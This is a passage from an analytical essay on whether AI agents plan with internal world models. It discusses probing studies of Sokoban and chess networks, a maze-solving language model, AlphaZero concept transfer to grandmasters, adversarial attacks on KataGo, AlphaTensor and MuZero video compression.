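If each step adds an error $\varepsilon$ of 1 centimetre and multiplies earlier errors by $L = 1.2$, the accumulated error is about 7 centimetres after 5 steps and 4.7 metres after 25. An agent that observes and replans every 5 steps restarts from a small error each time. If $L$ is 0.8, earlier errors shrink and the total never exceeds 5 centimetres, so replanning matters much less. *AdaReP* (2026) derives a similar result for learned models, showing that the performance lost by following an old plan grows with the accumulated prediction error and the sensitivity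 of the dynamics. Its method estimates both to decide when to replan.

On Wall, replanning raised the success rate from 54% to 88%. The second plan started from wherever the first had ended. Both searches followed DINO-WM's released protocol, which stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. With replanning, the round-trip check added almost nothing. A wrong move in an empty room can be corrected, since the next image shows where the agent is, and the second plan has less distance to cover.

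The cube task was harder, with success of 0.70 under replanning and 0.64 with a single uninterrupted plan. Adding the round-trip check to replanning raised success to 0.81, so better plans still helped. On CartPole, LeWM earned low reward from images even though its controller already replanned. A fresh observation corrects the starting state, but it doesn't make the model accurate over the longer stretch that the swing requires.

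Replanning also does not correct a model that wrongly predicts the effects of actions, because the same mistake returns in the next plan. It can still work if the predicted effects are in the right direction. An agent that expects to move one metre and moves two can turn back, but one whose model consistently swaps left and right will keep moving away from its goal. If the first action is irreversible, the agent cannot correct it by replanning.

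An agent that replans can reach its goal even when its predictions were wrong, as the agent that met the locked door did, so its success is weak evidence that the simulated futures were true. Testing a rollout's prediction requires executing its whole sequence of actions without correction and comparing the result with the prediction, as Tian and colleagues did.

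## Evidence of plans inside neural networks

When engineers build the world model as a separate part, researchers can read out the predictions in a rollout and compare them with reality. An implicit planner would simulate within its activations, so researchers first have to show that it simulates at all.

The network might instead have memorised responses. A chess network could learn that a certain arrangement of knight and king calls for a certain move without representing anything that happens afterwards. A network like that can play very well, so good play alone doesn't show that it plans.

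In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence how it acts. They looked for all three inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### An agent that pushes boxes

In this version of Sokoban, the agent moves around walls on an 8×8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 more for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 for every step.

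The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a type of recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The network makes three passes, called ticks, through its layers before each move. It has no separate world model and no search routine. After training on 900,000 levels, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. It can't have memorised their whole solutions, but it could still rely on patterns that recur across levels.

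Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network would store its plan square by square, and they probed for two quantities at each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each value is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the agent doesn't do so before the episode ends. The true values depend on the agent's later moves, so they are known only once the episode is over.

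The main probes are linear and see only the 32 numbers at one square, so they have just 160 adjustable parameters. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Most squares have the value "never", which means a probe could reach high accuracy by always giving that answer. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's calls that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and averaged it over the five values. A perfect probe scores 1. These are the averages for the middle layer:

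| What the probe predicts | What it sees | From the network | From the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next arrival | one square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next arrival | 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | one square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3×3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares in the input improves the raw-board probe a great deal but the network probe very little, so the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

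Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of actions, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes for those actions took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many parameters, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. This makes the positive results more convincing, since the method can evidently reject a hypothesis about how the agent plans.

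### Plans that grow and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They then decoded the plan after every tick to see how the routes formed. Some parts of a route grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several routes could grow during the same tick. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method of finding a path by working from both ends, except that ordinary search programs extend one path at a time.

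The network also dropped some routes from its plans. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates plans as well as forming them. They come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make plans easy to see, and they don't show how often the network drops bad routes.

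The network could also form routes in situations outside its training, such as boards with five or six boxes and even boards without the agent. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go round it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones.

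### More computation before the first move

If an agent searches for a plan rather than looking up a memorised response, extra time should help it. To test this, Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to five steps at the start of a level, which gave it up to 15 extra ticks. The board doesn't change during these steps, so the agent observes nothing new. Across 1,000 levels, the plans decoded during these steps became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did. The extra time also helped the agent solve more levels of medium and high difficulty, as Taufeeque and colleagues had found for another DRC agent in 2024.

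Specially built levels show that the agent needs more time when it must look further ahead. In each level, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns an immediate point but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra time when the corridors were two squares long, but it needed three extra steps to do so when they were 14 squares long.

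The decoded plans make search the better explanation for this result, although delays in passing information across the network could explain part of it. In the longest corridors, the planned path grew backward from the far box, and the plan to push the near box onto its target changed once that path reached the entrance. The network's layers pass most information between neighbouring squares, so facts about the far end of a corridor take time to reach the entrance whether or not the network is searching.

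### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. Each linear probe learns a vector $w_k$ for each value $k$, such as "left" or "never". To make the network represent a square as having that value, they added the vector to the square's activations $g$:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They built levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added "never" to the squares of the short path and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. They added nothing to the rest of the long path. In a second set of levels, they used the same method to make the agent push a box the long way round. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size. Each figure is an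 average over 200 levels and five separately trained or random probes:

| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Random vectors | Box takes long route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' effects varied greatly, and some often diverted the agent. Apparently, disturbing the activations along the short path is sometimes enough to divert it. But the trained vectors worked far more reliably, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues plotted, the decoded plan also switched to the long route.

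They also used the method to help the agent. In another 200 levels with a blockable corridor, the agent solved none when it had to act at once, but most of them when it first stood still for some extra steps. Bush and colleagues then made it act at once, but added a vector meaning that the agent would later step onto the target at the corridor's entrance, and it solved levels it would otherwise have failed. They had supplied the conclusion that the extra computation normally produces, with a similar effect. I find this the most persuasive experiment in the paper, because random damage is much less likely to make an agent solve a puzzle than take a detour.

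Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, had a group of AI research agents repeat part of this work. They gave the agents the trained Sokoban player and asked whether it plans, but withheld the findings and cut off web access. The agents recovered on average 8.33 of the 2025 paper's 11 main findings, as judged by a language model whose scores agreed well with a blinded expert's. The agents did best on the probing results and less well on the interventions, and they didn't find the bidirectional search. This is only weak confirmation, because Stephen Chung is an author of both papers and the language models may have seen the 2025 paper in their training data. Memory alone can't have been enough, though, because rival systems built on similar models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

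### Look-ahead in a chess network

The first detailed evidence of this kind came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search like MuZero's. They removed the search, and the network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network had learned from the results of an earlier version's searches, so, like MuZero's policy prior, it contains conclusions from those searches. The researchers investigated whether it also looks ahead itself.

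Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They discarded those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve them, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although nothing will move there until White's next turn.

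They tested this with activation patching, a causal intervention that replaces part of a network's activations with those from a different input. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the changed board. They measured the effect as the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives it.

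In the tenth layer, patching the square where White's second move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the square they had changed and the one where the first move lands. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

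Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which the information travels. A transformer moves information between squares through components called attention heads, and one head in the twelfth layer often carries it from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. When they set that single connection to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, and the effect was much larger than that of removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. The head clearly matters in those puzzles, but it can't be the whole mechanism, because the effect was smaller in most puzzles.

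Finally, they trained a probe to name White's second move from the activations on the current board. It gives each square $y$ a score

$$h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c,$$

where $h_y$ stands for the activations on that square, $h_{t_1}$ for those on the square where the first move lands, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ for what the probe learns. The square with the highest score is its prediction for where the second move lands, and a similar formula then predicts where the piece comes from. The probe was right 92% of the time. The same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights scored 15%.

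### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time, and only as far as White's second move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh counting both sides. Probes predicted the seventh move better than probes on a random network did, but with low accuracy. Patching the square of the fifth move had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. The effect was strongest when the opponent's last reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing there.

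Cruz also looked for evidence that Leela compares alternative lines, which is closer to planning than following one line. He used 609 puzzles, concentrating on positions where Leela was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that the prospects of both lines affect its choice.

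Little of this evidence involves the opponent's moves. Someone who simulates a chess line has to consider the reply, but both studies found that patching the square of a distinct reply had little direct effect, though probes find some information about replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best answer doesn't make the first move look worse. Either explanation could be right, but the network may also be recognising a pattern that links the player's own moves without working through the exchange. Cruz says he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

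A network's look-ahead can also be overridden. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that it describes as forgotten, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. According to its title, learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, a network can work out a good line internally without its move depending on the result. That line would not count as one of the planner's conclusions under the rule that a conclusion is a claim the planner's choice depends on.

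### A language model before and after it reasons

A language model agent can write out its reasoning before it acts, and researchers can examine what its activations contain before it starts writing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a maze as text and had to reach a goal one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to dense walls.

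The model's behaviour is mixed evidence of planning. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance, which is hard to explain if the model had memorised particular layouts. But when Arghal and colleagues put a key in mazes that had no door to unlock, the model picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Keys matter in many games and stories, so the model seems to have a habit of moving towards them that interferes with its plan.

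The probes recovered two things from the model's activations: a rough map showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several steps long. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations contained longer plans and more of the general layout, and afterwards they contained more precise information about the next action. The model's actions broadly agreed with the decoded information.

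If a probe can already decode a route when the model has only read the map, finding the same route in the model's written reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning discovered it. A fair test would compare the written route with the best plan a probe can decode before the writing begins. The early plan could itself come from simulation, because the network does a great deal of computation while it reads. However, decoding results alone aren't enough to distinguish simulation from a direct association between maps and routes.

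### Is the probe doing the planning?

A common objection to all these results is that the probe may work out the plan itself, for instance by learning that a box will probably move towards a nearby target.

The Sokoban probes are probably too simple to work out the plans themselves. A linear probe on one square can only add up 32 numbers with fixed weights, so it can't trace a path through a maze. The comparison with the raw board is weaker evidence than the gap in scores suggests. The input to a probe on one raw square shows only whether that square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent, whereas the network has already mixed information from many squares. A network with random weights would also mix it, so it makes a fairer baseline, and Jenner and colleagues used one for Leela.

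Interventions are stronger evidence than any baseline against the objection that the probe invented the plan. If it had, its vectors should steer the agent no better than random ones. They steered it much better, with the largest gap being 80.6% against 4.1%. The objection is stronger for the language model results. Arghal and colleagues found that the model stores its map non-linearly, so reading it takes a more powerful probe than the linear ones used for Sokoban. The prompt also contains the whole maze, which gives such a probe more information to use.

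### Forecasts and consequences

Even if the network itself represents its future actions, and the probe did not compute them, the network may not have simulated anything. It could have retrieved a whole sequence of moves that suited similar positions in training. Similarly, a commuter knows at her front door that she will turn left at the bank because she always does, without having to imagine the street. Retrieval could also explain the quantities that Bush and colleagues probed for, since these are by definition forecasts of what the agent will do.

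The routes that the network forms and then drops are harder to explain as forecasts of the agent's behaviour. A route through a corridor that the agent never takes is a poor forecast, but it makes sense as a candidate that failed an evaluation. The plans also changed to avoid walls that were added during a level, which never happens in training. This is some evidence against the view that the network starts with a crude guess and improves it by habit.

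In chess, Jenner and colleagues came closer to directly testing whether a network represents the consequences of a move. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece. A "rook head", for example, connects squares a rook could travel between. For the piece making White's second move, the team blocked the matching heads from carrying information out of the square it would move to, except to the square it would come from. In the checkmate puzzle, this would leave Leela able to represent the rook's move to h4 but not what the rook attacks from there. Across puzzles with further moves to come, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Recalling a stored sequence of moves would not require information about what a piece can do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

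Neither result proves that the network runs a model forward step by step. The proof that sufficiently general agents must have learned a predictive model doesn't show this either, because a network could contain such a model without using it to compare futures when it acts.

### Beyond grids and puzzles

Sokoban is unusually well suited to this kind of research. The rules are deterministic, the agent sees the whole board, and the network has a block of memory for every square. Boxes and targets are natural starting points for a search from both ends, whereas in many tasks it is unclear which end states to work back from. In chess, Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely to be necessary, and they make no claim about ordinary positions.

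Bush and colleagues have some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one design. They trained a DRC agent with nine layers and a single tick per move, and it represented the same two quantities in some of its later layers. So did a plain network with 24 blocks and no recurrent memory. In that network, predictions of box pushes improved until about the tenth block and predictions of the agent's own steps until about the sixteenth, so it may work out the boxes' routes first. Interventions worked in both networks but required vectors four times as strong. Preliminary probing of a DRC agent that plays Mini Pacman also found signs of planning. But these are all small grid worlds, and Bush and colleagues say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

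The language model result extends the evidence to another kind of network, but the task is similar because the maze is also a fully visible grid. Arghal and colleagues made the whole maze visible partly because language models, including the most capable ones they tried, did badly when they could see only part of it. Robots and software agents can usually see only part of their environment.

### Real plans that are wrong

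The blockable corridors give the strongest evidence that a conclusion comes from simulation. With extra computation steps, the agent goes from failing these levels to solving most of them, even though the network's weights and the board stay the same and no new observation arrives. Adding these steps is the implicit counterpart of giving MuZero a longer search, but it is a somewhat less clean test. MuZero's engineers can add simulations and nothing else, whereas extra steps give the network more time for every kind of computation, so something other than simulation could explain the improvement. The decoded paths and the successful interventions make that considerably less likely, at least for Sokoban.

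The probe scores provide almost no evidence about whether the agent's plans are correct. Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the agent went on to do, so if the agent was about to trap a box in a corner, a probe that decoded that plan would score perfectly. The intervention results have the same limit, since they show the agent following a worse route as readily as it had followed the better one. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so the decoded moves are correct largely because of how they selected the puzzles.

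Other people can check a decoded plan without trusting the network, by replaying the route under the real rules of Sokoban to see whether it gets the box to the target. Decoded plans could also help people predict an agent's next actions. But if a decoded route fails, the probe may be at fault. The decoded Sokoban plans often lack an arrow or contain a wrong one, yet the agent still solves nearly every level.

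## Discoveries checked by people, proofs and deployment

We can trust a decoded plan only as much as we trust the probe that decoded it. But people can test some planners' findings without a probe, such as a chess move, an algorithm or a smaller video file. Whether a successful test is evidence about learned world models depends on what the program used for its simulations.

### Exact rules and learned models

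AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of its game, while MuZero searches with learned dynamics that can predict the wrong position after a sequence of moves. Either search can still go wrong if the network incorrectly evaluates the positions where the search stops, or if the search never explores the opponent's best reply.

A discovery by AlphaZero therefore does not show whether a learned model could have replaced the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go using a learned model, but that result may not extend to a robot or a chemical plant, where no one has exact rules to compare the model with.

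### Looking for unfamiliar chess ideas

Researchers first looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* studied how the program's representations and play evolved, and found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

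They represent a concept as a vector $v$ in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they run AlphaZero's search from a position and take the line of play it prefers, together with a line it rejected because of a lower value or fewer visits. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The method looks for

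$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t\le T.$$

Schut and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute values in $v$, which favours vectors that are mostly zeros, so that each concept depends on few units. An all-zero vector would satisfy every constraint as written, so the inequality has to hold by some margin. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line, which leaves fewer vectors that fit the constraints.

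Suppose a network has only three units. After one move, their activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 1, 1) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (3, 6, 2) and (3, 2, 5). Only the second unit is higher in the preferred line both times, so $v$ puts all its weight there. Nobody knows yet what the second unit means in chess. To find out, one collects other positions in which $v$ separates the preferred line from the rejected one. Schut and colleagues call these positions prototypes.

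Most vectors found this way are useless or familiar, so the method filters them. To focus on ideas that the program learned late, it starts from positions where two versions of AlphaZero choose different moves. The versions are 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker.

Schut and colleagues next tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, which agreed with the final version on the best move in less than a fifth of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on prototypes improved its choices more than training on random positions did, both in the held-out prototypes and in random positions, so some of the benefit was general. This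 test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The last filter concerns novelty. Schut and colleagues took the main directions $u_i^h$ along which the activations vary in human grandmasters' games, and the corresponding directions $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games. They then measured how well $k$ directions of each type can reproduce the concept:

$$\min_\beta \Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_\gamma \Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2.$$

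A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

This score compares two collections of games, which is a rough guide to what people know, since a grandmaster can understand an idea and choose not to play it. It also measures whether the ideas were new to people, and they were probably not new to AlphaZero when its search ran. The student learned from the final network's policy prior, so AlphaZero could already produce the moves it taught without searching. Earlier searches had trained that prior, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they contributed to any concept.

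### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn the concepts. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

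| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average fits their counts, but the standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three zeros and two losses, all in whole puzzles, it must be about 0.3 or more. A rougher calculation uses only the direction of each change. If teaching had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten nonzero changes would be gains about 5.5% of the time. The result is suggestive, and Schut and colleagues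 say it should be seen only as a proof of concept.

The missing control group is a bigger problem than the sample size. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero plays a strange move, a grandmaster may just look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas and are harder to influence. That may be so, but the study can't show it. They could have given a second group of grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, the control they used for the artificial student. Because so few players of this strength were available, they chose to test more concepts instead.

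A puzzle also counted as solved when the grandmaster's move matched AlphaZero's. The table therefore measures how well the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, which is evidence that they learned something true only if AlphaZero was right.

In chess, people can often check that separately, because a plan consists of definite moves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6 and weakening the king's protection, and only then retreats to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade normally loses, but here White stands better. Schut and colleagues say White would be lost if Black's pawn were not on h6. Anybody can check this without AlphaZero by giving both positions to an unrelated chess engine or playing them out. The claim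 is new to most players and stated in moves that people can follow, even though nobody has a good verbal description of the concept that produced it.

### Strong play with a false evaluation

An unrelated engine is a useful check only if it doesn't share AlphaZero's mistakes. Go shows how persistent such mistakes can be. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. Like AlphaZero, most strong Go programs, including the open-source KataGo, combine a network with a search that uses the exact rules.

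*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to defeat KataGo. It wins by drawing KataGo into forming a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, and then capturing it. KataGo evidently treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack works even when KataGo searches up to 10 million positions per move, 12,500 times as many simulations as MuZero used in Go. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

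KataGo's simulated positions are all correct, so the fault must be in how it evaluates them or in which moves it examines. A faulty value function also misled the breadth-first search in Sokoban, but that search was artificial, whereas KataGo fails in its normal configuration, at a strength no human can match in ordinary games.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training new attackers. One beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developers then added examples from that attacker too, but another attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The original attack won more often against undefended versions, so the training did help. Yet a human can easily play correctly in the positions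 that defeat the program.

A record of victories therefore supports a planner's conclusions only in positions like those it has met. Ordinary opponents almost never build the shapes that expose this error, so years of strong play didn't reveal it. Somebody had to search for failures to find it, much as an optimiser finds adversarial plans in a learned model. The error also affects how much weight to give the grandmaster study. AlphaZero's preferred moves were chosen as correct precisely where they departed from human judgement, and KataGo's worst errors also depart from human judgement. AlphaZero's rating alone doesn't show that it was right in those chess puzzles, though nothing suggests that it was wrong.

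### Findings that algebra can check

The judgement that White stands better is hard to verify because it covers every reply Black could make. Other findings are only that something exists, and one example is enough to prove them. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built on AlphaZero and presented in 2022, produces findings of this type. It looks for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) using fewer multiplications.

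The idea is easier to see with complex numbers. Multiplying $a+bi$ by $c+di$ gives $(ac-bd)+(ad+bc)i$, which seems to need four multiplications. But three are enough:

$$p=ac,\qquad q=bd,\qquad s=(a+b)(c+d).$$

The real part is $p-q$. Expanding $s$ gives $ac+ad+bc+bd$, so $s-p-q$ is $ad+bc$, the imaginary part. This proves that the method works for all numbers, regardless of who or what thought of it.

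For matrices, one can record which products of entries contribute to which entry of the answer in a three-dimensional table of numbers, $\mathcal T$. A method that uses $R$ multiplications corresponds to a way of writing this table as a sum of $R$ simple tables:

$$\mathcal T=\sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r\otimes v_r\otimes w_r.$$

Each simple table comes from three lists of numbers, and its entry at position $(i,j,k)$ is the product of the $i$th number in the first list, the $j$th in the second and the $k$th in the third. AlphaTensor treats the problem as a game that starts with $\mathcal T$. Each move subtracts one simple table, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. The rules are just subtraction, so the program needs no learned model of them.

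The usual method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. For arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47. To check it, one adds up 47 simple tables and compares the sum with the 4,096 entries of $\mathcal T$. This check doesn't use AlphaTensor's value function, so a bad value function could have made AlphaTensor miss the method but couldn't have made a false one pass. The check does not establish that 47 is the minimum, because that would require ruling out every possible method with fewer multiplications.

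AlphaTensor's result passes the tests of truth and independent checking about as well as any result can. It is also objectively new, since no published method for that case used so few multiplications. But the result is guaranteed because the game and the check are exact. A planner with a learned model could use the same check on a similar problem, and its model's errors would then only waste time. Most questions about the physical world allow no such check, because finding out whether a plan works means carrying it out.

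### Measured savings in video compression

MuZero has at least one practical result of its own. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used it to control libvpx, a widely used program for compressing video in the VP9 format. For each frame, MuZero chooses a whole number from 0 to 255 that determines how coarsely libvpx stores the picture. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more of the limited number of bits available. If a video begins with a person talking and ends with a football match, using too many bits on the talking leaves too few for the match. Some frames also serve as references for others, so their quality affects those frames too.

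The compression program is available and exact, so a search could in principle have called it directly, but every simulated step would have required encoding a frame. MuZero instead used its learned dynamics function, with 200 simulations for each choice during training. Mandhane and colleagues rewarded the agent for beating its own past average on the same video at the same size limit. They also rewarded a second version for using fewer bits when it couldn't improve the picture.

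They then compared both versions with libvpx's standard controller on 3,062 five-second clips that the agents had not trained on. The first three rows of the table give the average change in file size at equal picture quality, as measured by PSNR, SSIM and VMAF. PSNR depends only on the average squared error of the pixels, while SSIM and VMAF are designed to reflect what viewers perceive.

| | Standard controller | MuZero | MuZero, second version |
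|---|---|---|---|
| Size at equal PSNR | baseline | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Size at equal SSIM | baseline | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| Size at equal VMAF | baseline | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Encodings over the size limit | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |

Anyone with the agent and the clips could repeat these measurements, because file size and pixel error are measured independently of MuZero's model. The savings are real but much smaller by VMAF than by PSNR, the measure used in the agent's reward. A planner can learn to increase its reward without learning to make video look better to people.

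The evidence that the savings came from simulation is weaker. When Mandhane and colleagues evaluated the agent, they turned the search off to save time and took the number the policy prior ranked highest, so anything the search had contributed was already in the prior. They did not train a comparable agent without a model, so we don't know how much of the saving such an agent would have achieved. The search also relied heavily on the prior to narrow the choice, because it had only 200 simulations for 256 possible numbers.

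Other parts of the design also mattered. When the researchers kept MuZero but replaced the self-competition reward with a more conventional one that subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit, the agent needed on average 256% more bits than libvpx for the same PSNR. They also found that the network had to predict picture quality and bits used, in addition to reward, before its model was good enough for search. This agrees with the Procgen experiments, where extra prediction targets improved MuZero more than planning did.

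Mandhane and colleagues extracted some readable lessons by plotting quality frame by frame. In one clip, the agent uses extra bits on a reference frame, and all the frames after it improve. In another, it saves bits for a scene change near the end, when the standard controller has run out. The agent receives statistics about every frame in advance, so it has learned how to handle the scene change, not how to predict it. An engineer could write "save bits for a late scene change" into an ordinary controller and measure the effect, which would test the lesson better than the agent's overall score does.

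### Correct predictions without the law

The lessons from video compression came from people who looked at what the agent did and guessed why it worked. People might learn more from the model itself. A network that predicts a system well enough may have found the law that governs it, and people could then read out that law. Planetary orbits are a good test of this because the law is known. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicts where a planet will go. Newton explained the ellipse by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to problems unrelated to orbits.

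In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicts a planet's next positions from its past ones, with no actions or search. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. This setup is close to that of the hypothetical society that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics, except that the experimenters know what the network should find.

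To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on the planet at each point. They reasoned that limited data can be filled in many ways, so the way a learner fills them in reveals what it already assumes. A network that had organised its predictions around Newton's law should have needed very little help to get the forces right, but this one predicted them poorly. When they used a program to find a formula that fitted the predicted forces, the formula bore no resemblance to Newton's, and different subsets of the data gave different formulas. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of special-purpose rules.

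They found a related pattern in the board game Othello. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and networks trained to predict legal moves tended to treat such boards as alike. This resembles a value-equivalent model that leaves out the lamp in the corridor, since neither training task required the missing distinction.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from avoidable design choices. Vafa's network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random initial vector, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after 20 billion training tokens, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a good map of space, the network can't calculate the distance to the sun, which it needs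 to calculate the force.

More data helps, but finer bins make the problem harder. In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of the map followed

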